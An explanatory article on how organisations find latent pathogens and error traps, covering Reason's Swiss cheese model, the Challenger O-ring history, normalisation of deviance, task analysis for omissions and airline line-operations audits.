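# How organisations find latent pathogens and error traps before they cause incidents

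## What are latent pathogens and error traps?

A latent pathogen is a weakness left in an organisation by earlier decisions that does no harm until it combines with other events. An error trap is a feature of a task or workplace that leads different people to make the same error. Both ideas are part of the study of accidents in hazardous work such as aviation, nuclear power, oil production and medicine. James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, did the most to popularise them.

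Reason first studied everyday absent-mindedness. He recorded his own slips, such as spooning cat food into a teapot, and soon involved his wife and students. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how the disasters of the 1980s, and the official reports on them, shifted his attention from the individual mind to the organisation around it. He called weaknesses in organisations "resident pathogens", drawing on his two years at medical school. A body can carry a pathogen for years and fall ill only after stress or exposure to a toxic agent, and Reason thought that organisations carry weaknesses in much the same way. These weaknesses are also called latent failures, latent errors and latent conditions.

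### The person approach and the system approach

When something goes wrong at work, people tend to ask first who did it. *Human error*, a short article by Reason in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000, called this the person approach. It attributes errors to mental causes such as forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, so the remedies are frightening posters, more procedures, retraining, discipline and the threat of lawsuits. Reason granted that the approach is attractive, because blaming a person is more satisfying than blaming an institution, and managers have an obvious interest in separating a person's error from the institution's responsibility.

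The system approach assumes that people will make errors even in the best organisations. It treats errors as consequences and looks for the upstream conditions that produced them. After an accident, investigators ask how and why the safeguards failed. Reason (1997), himself a psychologist, concluded in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* that most effective solutions to human performance problems belong to technical managers and regulators rather than to psychologists, because they concern the conditions under which people work.

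Reason based much of his case on two observations. The best people sometimes make the worst mistakes, and mishaps fall into patterns, with the same circumstances provoking similar errors whoever is involved. The second observation describes an error trap. Reason used the phrase in 2000 without formally defining it, but his description suggests a rough test, which is whether the error recurs when a different person is put in the same circumstances.

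Aircraft maintenance is the clearest example. In *Human Performance Problems in Maintenance*, Reason and Alan Hobbs pointed out that different people in different maintenance organisations, many of them very good, keep making the same blunders. In 1997, Hobbs had interviewed experienced aircraft maintainers and collected 86 safety incidents, nearly all involving human error. Reason also cited a finding that some 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless. That figure is a good argument against discipline as the main remedy, but weaker evidence for error traps, since people can make blameless slips anywhere. In *The Human Contribution*, Reason similarly wrote that health carers are not especially error-prone but do extremely error-provoking work.

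### Defences, active failures and the Swiss cheese model

A defence is anything meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. Some defences are engineered, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Others depend on people, such as an anaesthetist watching a monitor, or on procedures and administrative controls. Hazardous industries layer their defences so that if one fails, the next should still prevent harm.

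Reason's picture of this arrangement began in a pub in 1987, according to Larouzee and Le Coze, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a series of overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added the holes. In the version Reason published in 1990, the planes represented a whole organisation, from senior decision makers through line management, the preconditions for good work and the work itself to the defences. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. Reason adopted it in the 2000 article, in a simplified drawing for doctors where each slice is a defence and each hole is a weakness in that defence.

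*Swiss Cheese Model*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives a surgical example in which the hazard is an operation on the wrong side of the body. The slices include the convention for labelling left and right on scans, the rule that the surgeon signs the correct site when first meeting the patient, and a check of the record and the mark in the operating room. A hole in one slice usually does no damage. Harm occurs only when holes in many slices line up for a moment and let the hazard pass through all of them.

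In Reason's account, the holes come from active failures and latent pathogens, and nearly every adverse event involves both. An active failure is an error or rule violation by someone in direct contact with the patient or the system. Its effect on the defences is immediate and usually brief. The failure can be in execution or in planning, and the chapter *Why Do Errors Happen?* in the Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) illustrates the difference with a prescription. A doctor who chooses the right drug but writes 10 mg instead of the intended 1 mg has made a slip, which is a failure of execution. Choosing the wrong drug because the diagnosis is wrong is a mistake, which is a failure of planning, since the doctor carries out the action as intended.

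When a hazard gets through some defences but a later one stops it, the result is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. Reason grouped near misses with what he called "free lessons", and argued that an organisation cannot uncover its recurrent error traps without analysing such events in detail.

Reason wrote that the holes in real defences continually open, shut and shift their location, so the printed drawing is misleading in showing them as fixed. For example, when a second nurse who checks drug doses is called away from the bedside, a hole opens, and it closes when she returns. An inspector on a single visit therefore sees only some of the holes that matter. Holes made by active failures are brief, but those made by latent pathogens can last for years, which is one reason to think that searching for latent pathogens is more likely to succeed.

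The drawing doesn't distinguish between the two sorts of hole, and readers do miss the difference. Larouzee and Le Coze describe a 2005 questionnaire in which Perneger showed the diagram, without any text, to health professionals comfortable with the model. Only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes.

### What a latent pathogen is, and what it does

Reason (1990) gave his fullest early definition in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, a decade before the Swiss cheese model. He defined "latent failures" as decisions or actions whose damaging consequences can lie dormant for a long time. They become evident when they combine with local triggers, such as an active failure, a technical fault or an unusual state of the system, and together breach the defences. Their defining feature is that they were in the system well before anyone could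 have recognised that an accident was developing. The people most likely to create them work far from the machinery or the patient, as designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff.

In the 1990 paper, Reason traced latent failures mainly to the errors of high-level decision makers. By the 1997 book, he had changed the term "latent failure" to "latent condition". Larouzee and Le Coze report that Wreathall advised the change because a decision can leave a weakness behind without being an error. In the 2000 article, Reason wrote that the decisions that introduce pathogens may be mistaken but need not be, and that every strategic decision can introduce them.

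The 1990 definition identified the pathogen with the decision, while the later one identifies it with the conditions that the decision creates. This changes what people need to look for. If they look only for bad decisions, they will miss the pathogens that came from sensible ones. If they examine the present state of alarms, staffing and procedures, they may find pathogens from both kinds of decision, and they don't need to settle who was at fault.

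Reason described two ways that latent pathogens cause harm. They can create conditions in the local workplace that provoke errors, such as time pressure, understaffing, fatigue, inexperience or inadequate equipment. They can also create lasting weaknesses in the defences without any error by front-line workers. Examples include alarms that nobody trusts, procedures that nobody can follow, and faults in design or construction. After studying accident reports such as the one on the space shuttle Challenger, Reason added a separate path to his 1993 diagram, running directly from management decisions to weakened defences.

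It is through the first effect that latent pathogens produce error traps. A study of an Italian-style hospital pathway is not needed to see it;

 a mistake in programming a machine is example enough. The active failure is the wrong instruction that somebody enters. In *Impact of ED Organization with a Holding Area and a Dedicated Team*, a paper on emergency departments, the latent error behind it is that the institution uses several different software codes, which makes such mistakes likelier. The mixture of codes is the pathogen, and the moment at which a programmer has to remember which code applies is the trap.

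In 1990, Reason described the links between latent pathogens and error traps as many-to-many. Poor training can show up as high workload, time pressure or a misjudged hazard, and time pressure can come from bad scheduling, procedures, training or maintenance. So an organisation that has found a trap may still not know which pathogen produced it, and if it removes only the trap, the pathogen can produce others. It is also unclear whether every trap has a pathogen behind it. The maintenance errors that recur across many organisations seem to owe a good deal to the nature of the task, which no single employer chose.

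### One ward, all the terms

A hypothetical hospital needs more infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a vein at a set rate. Its usual supplier cannot deliver for months, so the hospital buys a second model. Staff enter the rate in millilitres per hour on the old pump and in milligrams per hour on the new one. The purchase was reasonable because patients needed pumps, but the mixed stock is a latent pathogen, even though it causes no incidents for two years.

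Using both old and new pumps on the ward has created an error trap, because the new pumps are set in milligrams an hour and the old ones in millilitres an hour. Suppose a doctor prescribes a strong painkiller at 5 milligrams an hour, from a solution with 5 milligrams in each millilitre. The correct entry is 5 on a new pump and 1 on an old one. A nurse who has used new pumps all week keys 5 into an old one, and the patient starts to receive 25 milligrams an hour, five times the prescribed dose. Keying in the wrong number is the active failure, and both senior nurses and newcomers do it.

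Two defences could catch the wrong number. The first is an alarm, but the hospital set the same numerical limit, 20, on both models, so an entry of 5 doesn't trigger it on either. This lasting hole in the defences is the pathogen's second effect. The second defence is a colleague who checks each setting. During the day she notices the wrong number before the infusion starts, and the ward has a near miss. One night an emergency takes her to another room, so neither defence catches the error and the patient stops breathing.

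A manager who follows the person approach retrains the nurse, while one who follows the system approach asks about the units, the alarm limit and the night staffing. The manager could have asked the same questions after the near miss.

### Hazards, triggers and root causes

The painkiller on that ward would be a hazard even in a perfectly run hospital. A latent pathogen is a weakness in how the organisation handles the hazard. A trigger is different from both. Reason counted the unusually low temperature on the night before the Challenger launch as a local trigger, and the pathogen was a booster design that relied on seals which turned out to be brittle.

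The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open because of several active failures. The latent pathogens were an overworked, short-handed crew and strong management pressure to keep to the schedule, both present before the ship sailed.

Chernobyl is harder to classify. The operators switched off one safety system after another, and Reason treated these acts as active failures. But the test plan required them to switch off the emergency core cooling system. That part of the plan looks like a latent pathogen on Reason's definition, since somebody wrote it earlier and elsewhere. The same disabled defence can therefore result from both an active failure and a latent pathogen, which differ in when the weakness entered the system and who put it there.

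Investigators assign root causes after an event, and not all root causes are latent pathogens. Reason's 1990 paper drew on an analysis by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, of 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984. The analysts identified 387 root causes, of which 52% were human performance problems, 33% design deficiencies, 7% manufacturing deficiencies, 3% external causes and 5% other or unknown. Reason concluded that operators had initiated only about 8% of the total. He did not show the calculation, but the figure matches the share for failure to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human performance problems. The result therefore depends on how the causes were categorised, and a less generous reader might also have attributed some of the "lack of knowledge or training" to the operators. Either way, the list includes active failures and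 outside events as well as pathogens. It also leaves out pathogens that had not yet caused an event, which are the ones an organisation would most like to find.

### The claim that they can be found in advance

Reason's central claim is that people can find and fix latent pathogens before an adverse event occurs. He argued that active failures take forms that are often hard to foresee, whereas latent pathogens already exist and can be examined. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming even if people swat them one by one, and latent pathogens to the swamps where the mosquitoes breed.

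Reason made the claim more cautiously in 1990 than in 2000. In the earlier paper he wrote that pathogens can be assessed "given adequate access and system knowledge", a condition he left out of the later article. He also called the metaphor "far from being a workable theory". An older theory, that some people are accident-prone by nature, had failed when researchers found that the people in this group kept changing. Reason wrote that the pathogen metaphor would fail too if investigators could recognise pathogens only in retrospect, in relation to one particular accident. To avoid that, somebody would have to establish general indicators of an organisation's ill health and show that they are connected with accidents across many kinds of system. After an accident, it is easy to show that a weakness existed beforehand, but accident reports alone cannot establish whether anyone could have recognised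 it at the time or whether removing it would have prevented harm.

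## How do they build up, and how do they lead to an accident?

*Why Do Errors Happen?* cites analyses that traced contributing events back to two years before the Three Mile Island reactor accident of 1979 and nine years before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. When a latent pathogen lies dormant for that long, somebody usually knows something about it. Barry Turner, Jens Rasmussen, Diane Vaughan and Charles Perrow each tried to explain why it persists anyway, or why it eventually does so much damage.

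### The incubation period

Turner, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, studied official inquiries into British accidents over an eleven-year period and published *Man-Made Disasters* in 1978. A retrospective on his work, *Barry Turner*, sets out the sequence he found. An organisation starts with shared beliefs about its hazards and with precautions that fit those beliefs. Events that contradict the beliefs then accumulate during an incubation period, without anyone noticing or understanding them. A precipitating event exposes the gap in the defences, and the disaster follows at once. People revise their beliefs only after the rescue work.

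Turner gave several reasons why people miss the contradictory events. They hold rigid beliefs and dismiss complaints from outsiders. They may concentrate on what he called a decoy, a real problem that hides a bigger one. In a complicated situation, many people each hold a piece of the information and nobody holds enough of it. When regulations fall out of date, nobody pays much attention to violations. People are also reluctant to fear the worst. Turner added that powerful groups specify which hazards they recognise, so someone who sees a different danger may have to argue against the official definition. In a summary of Turner's work that Ansell quotes in *Disaster Incubation*, Andrew Hopkins adds that the information may not fit any category the organisation already uses.

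The fire at King's Cross underground station in London in November 1987 killed 31 people. According to the trade magazine SHP, the Underground had already recorded some 800 fires. After so many, staff could easily have treated the next small fire as routine.

Reason thought that Turner's attention to culture enriched his own idea of latent pathogens, but Turner's idea of incubation is narrower in one respect. Turner counted an event as part of the incubation only if people failed to perceive it or misread it, whereas people may already know about a latent pathogen. With Challenger, for example, engineers had measured the problem, written memos about it and given it a reference number.

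### Drift towards the boundary

Turner mainly explained why weaknesses go unnoticed. Rasmussen, who worked on industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, gave a reason why they grow in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company fails financially; beyond the second, the workload becomes unacceptable; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe.

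People constantly vary how they work, because conditions change and no instruction covers everything. Rasmussen compared these variations to the random movement of gas molecules. But managers push to keep the work financially viable, and workers look for ways to save effort. Under both pressures, the small variations add up to a drift towards the safety boundary.

Layered defences make this boundary hard to see. Suppose nurses on a busy ward stop double-checking doses because the pumps have alarms. Nothing goes wrong, because the alarms still work. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers postpone repairs to the alarms because they assume nurses still double-check the doses. Each group has saved work in a way that looks safe, but has unknowingly moved the other's safety boundary. Rasmussen concluded that defences of this kind are likely to degenerate over time wherever cost pressure dominates.

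Rasmussen drew the same pattern for the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*. His diagram includes added equipment on the ship, overloaded trucks, excess passengers, time pressure from the operations managers, and their decision to transfer the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth was different. People in separate departments and companies made these choices at different times, and none of them could easily see how the choices combined. He argued that if someone had prevented the error that triggered an accident like this, another error would very likely have triggered it later.

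His evidence came from court reports on accidents such as Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Its weakness is that such reports leave out companies that faced the same pressure but never had a disaster. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigations in general. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a later computer simulation that reproduced the drift, but its builders started from Rasmussen's own description. The simulation supports the internal logic of his account but does not show how common the drift is in real companies.

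### Normalisation of deviance and the Challenger launch

In Rasmussen's account, practice moves towards the boundary. Vaughan, a sociologist, described how the standard can move too. In the normalisation of deviance, people gradually accept a departure from a safety standard because nothing bad has followed from it. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), where she rejected the view that NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that AI developers are drifting in the same way. They list four mechanisms from this literature: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, the erosion of independent oversight, and "structural secrecy", Vaughan's term for how the division of labour and reporting lines keep information from the people who need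 it.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* attributed the loss to a failed joint in the right-hand solid rocket booster. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built each booster from steel segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Nobody at Thiokol or NASA originally expected hot gas to touch the rings.

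In a 1977 test, engineers pressurised a booster case with water and found that the joint bent open, although Thiokol's analysis had predicted that it would close. Thiokol's engineers did not think this would cause significant problems, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, did. He called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable" and wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either memo, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

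In 1980, an outside committee reviewing the shuttle's fitness to fly also questioned the joint and recommended full-scale tests. NASA responded that existing and planned tests were enough. That November, NASA classified the joint as "1R", meaning its failure could destroy the vehicle but it had a backup. Yet according to the same entry, nobody could verify that the second ring would seal above about 40% of the maximum expected pressure. When the commission later showed the entry to Arnold Aldrich, the manager of the shuttle programme, he said he would have classified the joint as 1, the category for parts with no backup.

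The first damage in flight came in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission, when hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). Marshall did not raise it at the top-level review before the next flight or enter it in its own problem-tracking system. Thiokol blamed holes in the putty that protected the rings and began testing other ways of applying it. In December 1982, after further tests, Marshall finally accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup and changed the classification to 1. The shuttle kept flying with the same joint. The commission wrote that as the damage recurred, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they considered acceptable.

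By 1985, a backup ring had also eroded, in a nozzle joint on mission 51-B, which indicated that the primary seal there had failed. Marshall imposed a launch constraint, which formally bars flights until someone resolves or waives the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. According to the Rogers Commission, his level of management believed there was ample margin to fly with eroded rings as long as the joints passed a leak check at 200 pounds per square inch.

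On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature at liftoff would be about 26°F (−3°C), far outside their experience. Thiokol at first advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), and Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, presented the case against launching by telephone conference that evening. Boisjoly was one of the strongest opponents of this launch, but he had accepted the damage on previous ones. Tests suggested that the backup ring could keep contact with the metal for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, and he told the commission that this had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly under normal circumstances. He objected to this launch because the cold took it outside the conditions for which that reason held.

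NASA officials said the engineers' data "didn't hold together", the Los Angeles Times reported in *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Thiokol's managers then reversed the company's advice, although its engineers still objected. The Rogers Commission later plotted O-ring damage against temperature twice, first for only the flights with damage and then for every flight. Only the second plot can show whether cold launches suffer damage more often than warm ones, because the first leaves out the undamaged flights.

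Insiders' knowledge of the danger depended on where they worked. Thiokol's engineers and Marshall's project managers knew about the erosion and the cold, but the Marshall managers thought the margin adequate. Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the senior official responsible for the launch, did not know about the launch constraint or the waivers. Stanley Reinartz, Marshall's shuttle project manager, confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to take Thiokol's concerns up to Aldrich's level. William Lucas, the head of Marshall, said that the reporting chain did not require him to pass them on. The commission was surprised that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference.

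The commission judged the managers more harshly than Vaughan did. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's conclusion that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The commission also wrote that NASA minimised the problem in briefings. Vaughan thought the people who approved the launch sincerely believed it was safe. The commission's own evidence about the supposed margin supports her view, though sincerity does not excuse six waivers that senior officials never heard about. An investigator who suspects concealment looks for what people left out of their reports, while one who suspects normalisation also reads the reports themselves, where a contradiction like the one in the 1980 entry may be in plain view.

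### Complexity and tight coupling

Turner, Rasmussen and Vaughan focused mostly on the years before an accident, while Perrow was more interested in how a system's structure lets small failures become a large one. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he identified two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways that people don't expect or can't see, often because one part serves several functions, which all fail when it does. A system is tightly coupled when its steps follow quickly in a fixed order, with little slack and few possible substitutions.

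At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the control room's instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators could not work out in time what was happening inside the reactor. *Why Do Errors Happen?* gives some of Perrow's other examples. Nuclear plants and aircraft are both complex and tightly coupled. Dams are tightly coupled, but their parts interact in expected ways. Universities are complex but loosely coupled, so a bad decision in one department can usually be contained there.

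In a complex system, one latent pathogen can affect several defences by routes nobody has mapped. Tight coupling leaves people little time to close a hole once a hazard starts to pass through it. Perrow went further, arguing that some accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems are inevitable, whatever safety devices people add. In his early work, he attributed a substantial minority of accidents to unexpected interactions. He later attributed only a few disasters to them, and the vast majority to organisational and cultural factors. The second edition of Turner's book, which Nick Pidgeon completed after Turner's death, also argues that complexity and coupling are difficult to apply in practice and may not be fully separate properties.

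### Why one weakness can defeat several defences

Challenger's joint had two sealing rings, but when the joint bent open, the same movement pushed the first ring into the gap and unseated the second. Anyone who treated the rings as independent would have badly overestimated the protection they gave. The same overestimate happens when defences depend on the same staff, and a calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much difference that shared dependence makes.

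Suppose a hazard reaches people only if all three defences fail. Staff are overloaded 5% of the time. Each defence fails 1% of the time in normal conditions and 10% of the time when staff are overloaded. Within either condition, the defences fail independently of each other.

| | Normal conditions | Staff overloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time | 95% | 5% |
| Each defence fails | 1% | 10% |
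| All three fail together | 1 in a million | 1,000 in a million |

On average, each defence fails 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45% of the time. An analyst who knows only this average, and assumes that the defences are independent, cubes 0.0145 and expects about 3 joint failures per million. The correct method is to calculate the joint failure rate in each condition and then take the weighted average. This gives 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1,000, or about 51 per million, which is about 17 times the analyst's estimate. About 98% of these failures happen during the 5% of the time when staff are overloaded.

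The analyst has measured every defence correctly but is wrong about how often they fail together, because the overall failure rates don't show whether the failures coincide. The mistake also affects the choice of remedy. Adding a fourth defence of the same kind would reduce joint failures to about 5 per million, whereas ending the overload would reduce them to 1 per million with the original three.

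Real defences can be worse than this, because two checks carried out by the same tired person may not be independent even within one shift. Rasmussen and Turner both denied that major accidents are mainly coincidences of unrelated failures, and the calculation shows why a shared cause is often the better explanation. When three defences have failed at once, a good first question is what they had in common.

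### What to look for

People searching for shared causes can list, for each hazard, what every defence against it relies on, such as a particular shift, supplier, power source, budget or assumption. They can then look closely at anything that appears more than once. They also need to test the defences together and under strain, since separate tests on quiet days would miss the overload in the example.

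Tolerated anomalies often show up in an organisation's records as waivers that managers keep renewing, limits that have widened after each breach, and faults that stay open while the official explanation changes. Anyone reviewing these records can ask what evidence justified each relaxation. If the only answer is that nothing has gone wrong so far, the organisation may be normalising deviance.

The third place to look is the gap between the rules and work as done, which is how people actually carry out a task. Most such gaps are harmless. Rasmussen pointed out that people almost never follow instructions to the letter, and that civil servants can go on strike by following every rule exactly. A gap matters more when it removes a defence that somebody else is counting on, so searchers have to compare what different departments assume about one another. Compliance is not much reassurance either.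 NASA followed its formal review procedure for Challenger's last flight, but the several inches of paperwork it produced did not mention the O-rings.

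## How are error traps found in a particular task?

An error trap belongs to a particular task, so people have to examine that task closely to find one. The simplest method is to go through a list of the task's steps at a desk. The most elaborate is a simulation, in which a hospital stages an emergency in a working department and the staff find out what goes wrong.

### Scoring the steps that are easy to leave out

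Leaving out a necessary step is the most common human error. People may never include the step in their plan, forget it before it is due, skip it while they are busy, or fail to notice its absence afterwards. In *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, Reason (2002) argued that the steps people tend to omit have recognisable features, so an analyst can identify them in advance. The analyst lists the steps of the task, scores each one for those features, and adds reminders for the steps with high scores.

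Reason's example was photocopying. Suppose someone copies a ten-page document one page at a time. In a simplified version of the scoring, a step gets one point if the person already has all the copies, one if the page is out of sight, and one if no later step requires removing it.

| Step | Copies already made | Out of sight | No later step requires it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a page on the glass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
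| Press the start button | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove an earlier page | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the last page | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Someone photocopying a ten-page document one sheet at a time uses the same movement to take each page off the glass. They have to remove page nine before they can copy page ten, but they can walk away with a full set of copies and leave page ten under the lid.

Reason asked 95 people to rate how common 15 possible omissions in photocopying were. Leaving the last original behind was rated the most common, as he had predicted. This is decent support for the scoring, although people may overestimate how common an omission is when it forces them to walk back to the machine. A count of pages left on the glass would have been better evidence.

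Reason also asked 147 undergraduates how they remembered things they had to do, and they most often named sticky notes, diary entries and lists. Ten academic psychologists then judged these strategies against five criteria for a good reminder. Reason concluded that timely and well-placed reminders would prevent a substantial share of omissions. That is plausible, but none of these studies compared how often people left out a step with and without a reminder. For the photocopier, a beep after the last copy would probably work better than a notice on the wall, because it comes when the person is about to leave.

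Aircraft maintenance has a harder version of the problem. Researchers illustrate it with a bolt that carries eight nuts, each marked differently. A mechanic can take the nuts off in only one order, because each one blocks the next. When putting them back, the mechanic has eight choices for the first nut, seven for the second, and so on, which gives 40,320 possible orders, only one of them right. If the mechanic can also leave nuts off, the number of possible results rises to 109,601.

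These numbers count the ways to go wrong and don't give the probability of an error, since nobody reassembles a bolt at random. They still show why reassembly is the more dangerous half of the job. The nuts can come off in only one order, but to put them back the mechanic has to get the order from memory or paper. The marks on the nuts help only if somebody wrote down their sequence. A mechanic who lays the nuts out in a row as they come off has a free reminder of the order.

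Reminders such as checklists can fail too. Dismukes (2007) discussed five accidents in which experienced pilots forgot a simple step they had carried out thousands of times. In each case, the other pilot did not notice the omission, and the crew did not catch it when they ran the relevant checklist. Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi describe an operations manual under which the first officer ran a short checklist after engine start silently and from memory, then announced that it was complete. A checklist run this way depends on the same memory it is supposed to back up. They mainly recommend redesigning the work so that pilots have less to remember for later and fewer things to do at once.

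Task analysis also depends on an accurate list of steps. An analyst who copies the list from the written procedure will miss whatever people do differently in practice. The scoring covers only omissions, so it would not cover the error of the nurse who keyed 5 into the wrong pump on the hypothetical ward with two models of infusion pump.

### Looking for error precursors before a job

The nurse's mistake depended on circumstances that a list of steps would leave out, such as which pump she had used all week. The US Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) calls such circumstances error precursors and sorts them into four groups. The table applies these groups to the ward.

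| Group | Typical precursors | On the ward with two pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Task demands | Time pressure, high workload | Staff have to convert between two units |
| Work environment | Distractions, confusing displays | Both models are in use side by side |
| Individual capabilities | Unfamiliarity, lack of knowledge | A newcomer has used only one model |
| Human nature | Habit, overconfidence | A nurse has keyed in milligrams all week |

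Workers can use the list in a briefing of a few minutes before a job. The supervisor and crew go through the steps, pick out those where an error would do most harm, and ask which precursors are present that day. They then change the conditions or add a check. On the ward, the senior nurse might keep the old pumps out of use for the night, or ask a colleague to read the units aloud before anyone starts an infusion.

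EFCOG, a group of the department's contractors, publishes a short list of the more common precursors and treats "error precursor" and "error trap" as the same thing. The two overlap, but a precursor such as tiredness leaves with the worker, whereas a confusing display stays and can mislead the next shift too. Removing the display therefore protects more people than replacing the worker. Habit is harder to classify because everyone has habits, and they become part of a trap when a task requires people to act against them.

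According to EFCOG, precursors are "noticeable, even obvious, if people look for them". This is probably true of a rushed schedule or a missing label. The claim is less convincing for a faulty understanding of the equipment, which EFCOG also lists as a precursor, because someone who misunderstands a machine usually thinks they understand it. A crew that has worked around a broken gauge for years may also not think to mention it.

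The list also has a statistical weakness. The department's full list draws partly on a database of events kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. If time pressure appears in most of those events, it might cause errors, or it might be present in most jobs. To tell the difference, researchers would need to know how often people worked under time pressure and nothing went wrong. The first plot of Challenger's O-ring damage had the same defect, since it left out the flights without damage. The full list also draws on research in ergonomics and human factors, which can supply some of the missing comparisons. Even so, EFCOG's ranking of precursors "by order of impact" deserves some caution.

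Long lists also produce many warnings. Suppose a crew checks for 30 precursors, each present in one job in ten, independently of the others. The average job will have three, and only about 4% of jobs (0.9 to the power of 30) will have none. A crew that finds something every day may soon treat the briefing as a formality. The question about harmful steps keeps the briefing useful by directing attention to the few places where a precursor matters.

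### Observing normal flights

A briefing relies on what the crew can say about their own work. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a scheduled flight and records what the pilots do. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin developed the method in 1991 with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, later endorsed it, and its *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002) is the manual for airlines.

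Airlines already had other information about their pilots, but it left gaps. In a simulator, pilots follow procedures because they have no schedule to keep. Flight recorders show what the aircraft did but not why the crew flew it that way. Incident reports tend to omit the shortcuts that pilots have come to regard as normal.

Much of the manual is about trust, because the method depends on pilots behaving naturally in front of an observer. Management and the pilots' association sign an agreement before the audit begins. The observers, most of them pilots, train for about two days. They ask each crew for permission, and a crew can refuse without giving a reason. They don't record names, dates or flight numbers, and they send their forms to the Texas researchers instead of the airline. ICAO wrote that the researchers had conducted more than 6,000 observations and that nobody had ever used one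 to discipline a pilot.

Observers sort what they see into threats, errors and undesired aircraft states:

- A threat comes from outside the cockpit and makes the flight harder to manage. Bad weather is a threat, and so is a fuelling mistake by ground staff, although it is an error on their part.
- An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what they or the airline intended or expected.
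- An undesired aircraft state is a situation of unnecessary risk, such as flying at the wrong altitude.

For example, a controller gives a crew a late change of altitude, which is a threat. One pilot sets 5,000 feet instead of 6,000, which is an error. If the other pilot corrects the setting in time, the observer codes the error as inconsequential. If neither pilot notices, the aircraft descends below 6,000 feet and is in an undesired state until somebody brings it back. In the manual, a crew "traps" an error when it catches one, which is almost the opposite of what an error trap does.

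One wrong altitude could be a simple lapse. If many crews make the same error at the same airport or with the same checklist, the airport or checklist is a more likely explanation. The analysts therefore pool the flights and look for patterns, which allows the audit to find error traps even though the observers record only individual errors.

Bob Helmreich, who led the Texas project, described the results of six audits in Flight Safety Australia magazine (2001). Crews met at least one threat on 72% of flights and made at least one error on 68%. The most common errors were in entering data into the flight computer or the autopilot control panel, followed by errors with checklists. About 85% of errors had no consequences. The other 15% led to an undesired state or a further error, and these were not spread evenly across the error types. The last column below is calculated from Helmreich's figures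 in the other two.

| Type of error | Share of all errors | Consequential within this type | Share of all consequential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional non-compliance | 54% | 2% | 7% |
| Procedural | 29% | 23% | 46% |
| Communication | 6% | 13% | 5% |
| Proficiency | 5% | 69% | 24% |
| Decision | 6% | 43% | 18% |

An airline that only counted errors would put most of its effort into deliberate rule-breaking, which directly caused few of the problems. Procedural errors, where the crew tried to follow the procedure but made a mistake, caused almost half. Helmreich still argued that rule-breaking matters, because crews who broke a rule were almost twice as likely to make another type of error, and those errors were nearly twice as likely to have consequences. It is unclear from these figures whether breaking rules makes flights riskier or whether careless crews both break more rules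 and make more of the other errors.

The results differed a good deal between airlines. Helmreich found that 22% of threats arose before take-off, while Loukopoulos and colleagues cite another audit in which 75% of "safety-threatening factors" did. An airline therefore can't safely assume that another's findings apply to its own flights.

ICAO describes the airline that pioneered the method in more detail. Between 1996 and 1998, observers recorded errors on 74 of 100 flight segments, with an average of two per segment. The airline set up committees on the main problems, rewrote checklists, and replaced its description of a perfect approach with defined tolerances. The share of errors that crews caught rose from 15% to 55%. Checklist errors fell from 25% to 15%, and approaches that failed the stability criteria fell from 34.2% to 13.1%, even though the criteria had become stricter.

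These figures are encouraging, but they come from an organisation that was promoting the method, and there was no comparison airline. If the checklist percentages are based on about 50 flights in each year, the fall could easily be due to chance. The improvement in approaches is more convincing because it is larger and the airline's flight recorders showed a similar improvement.

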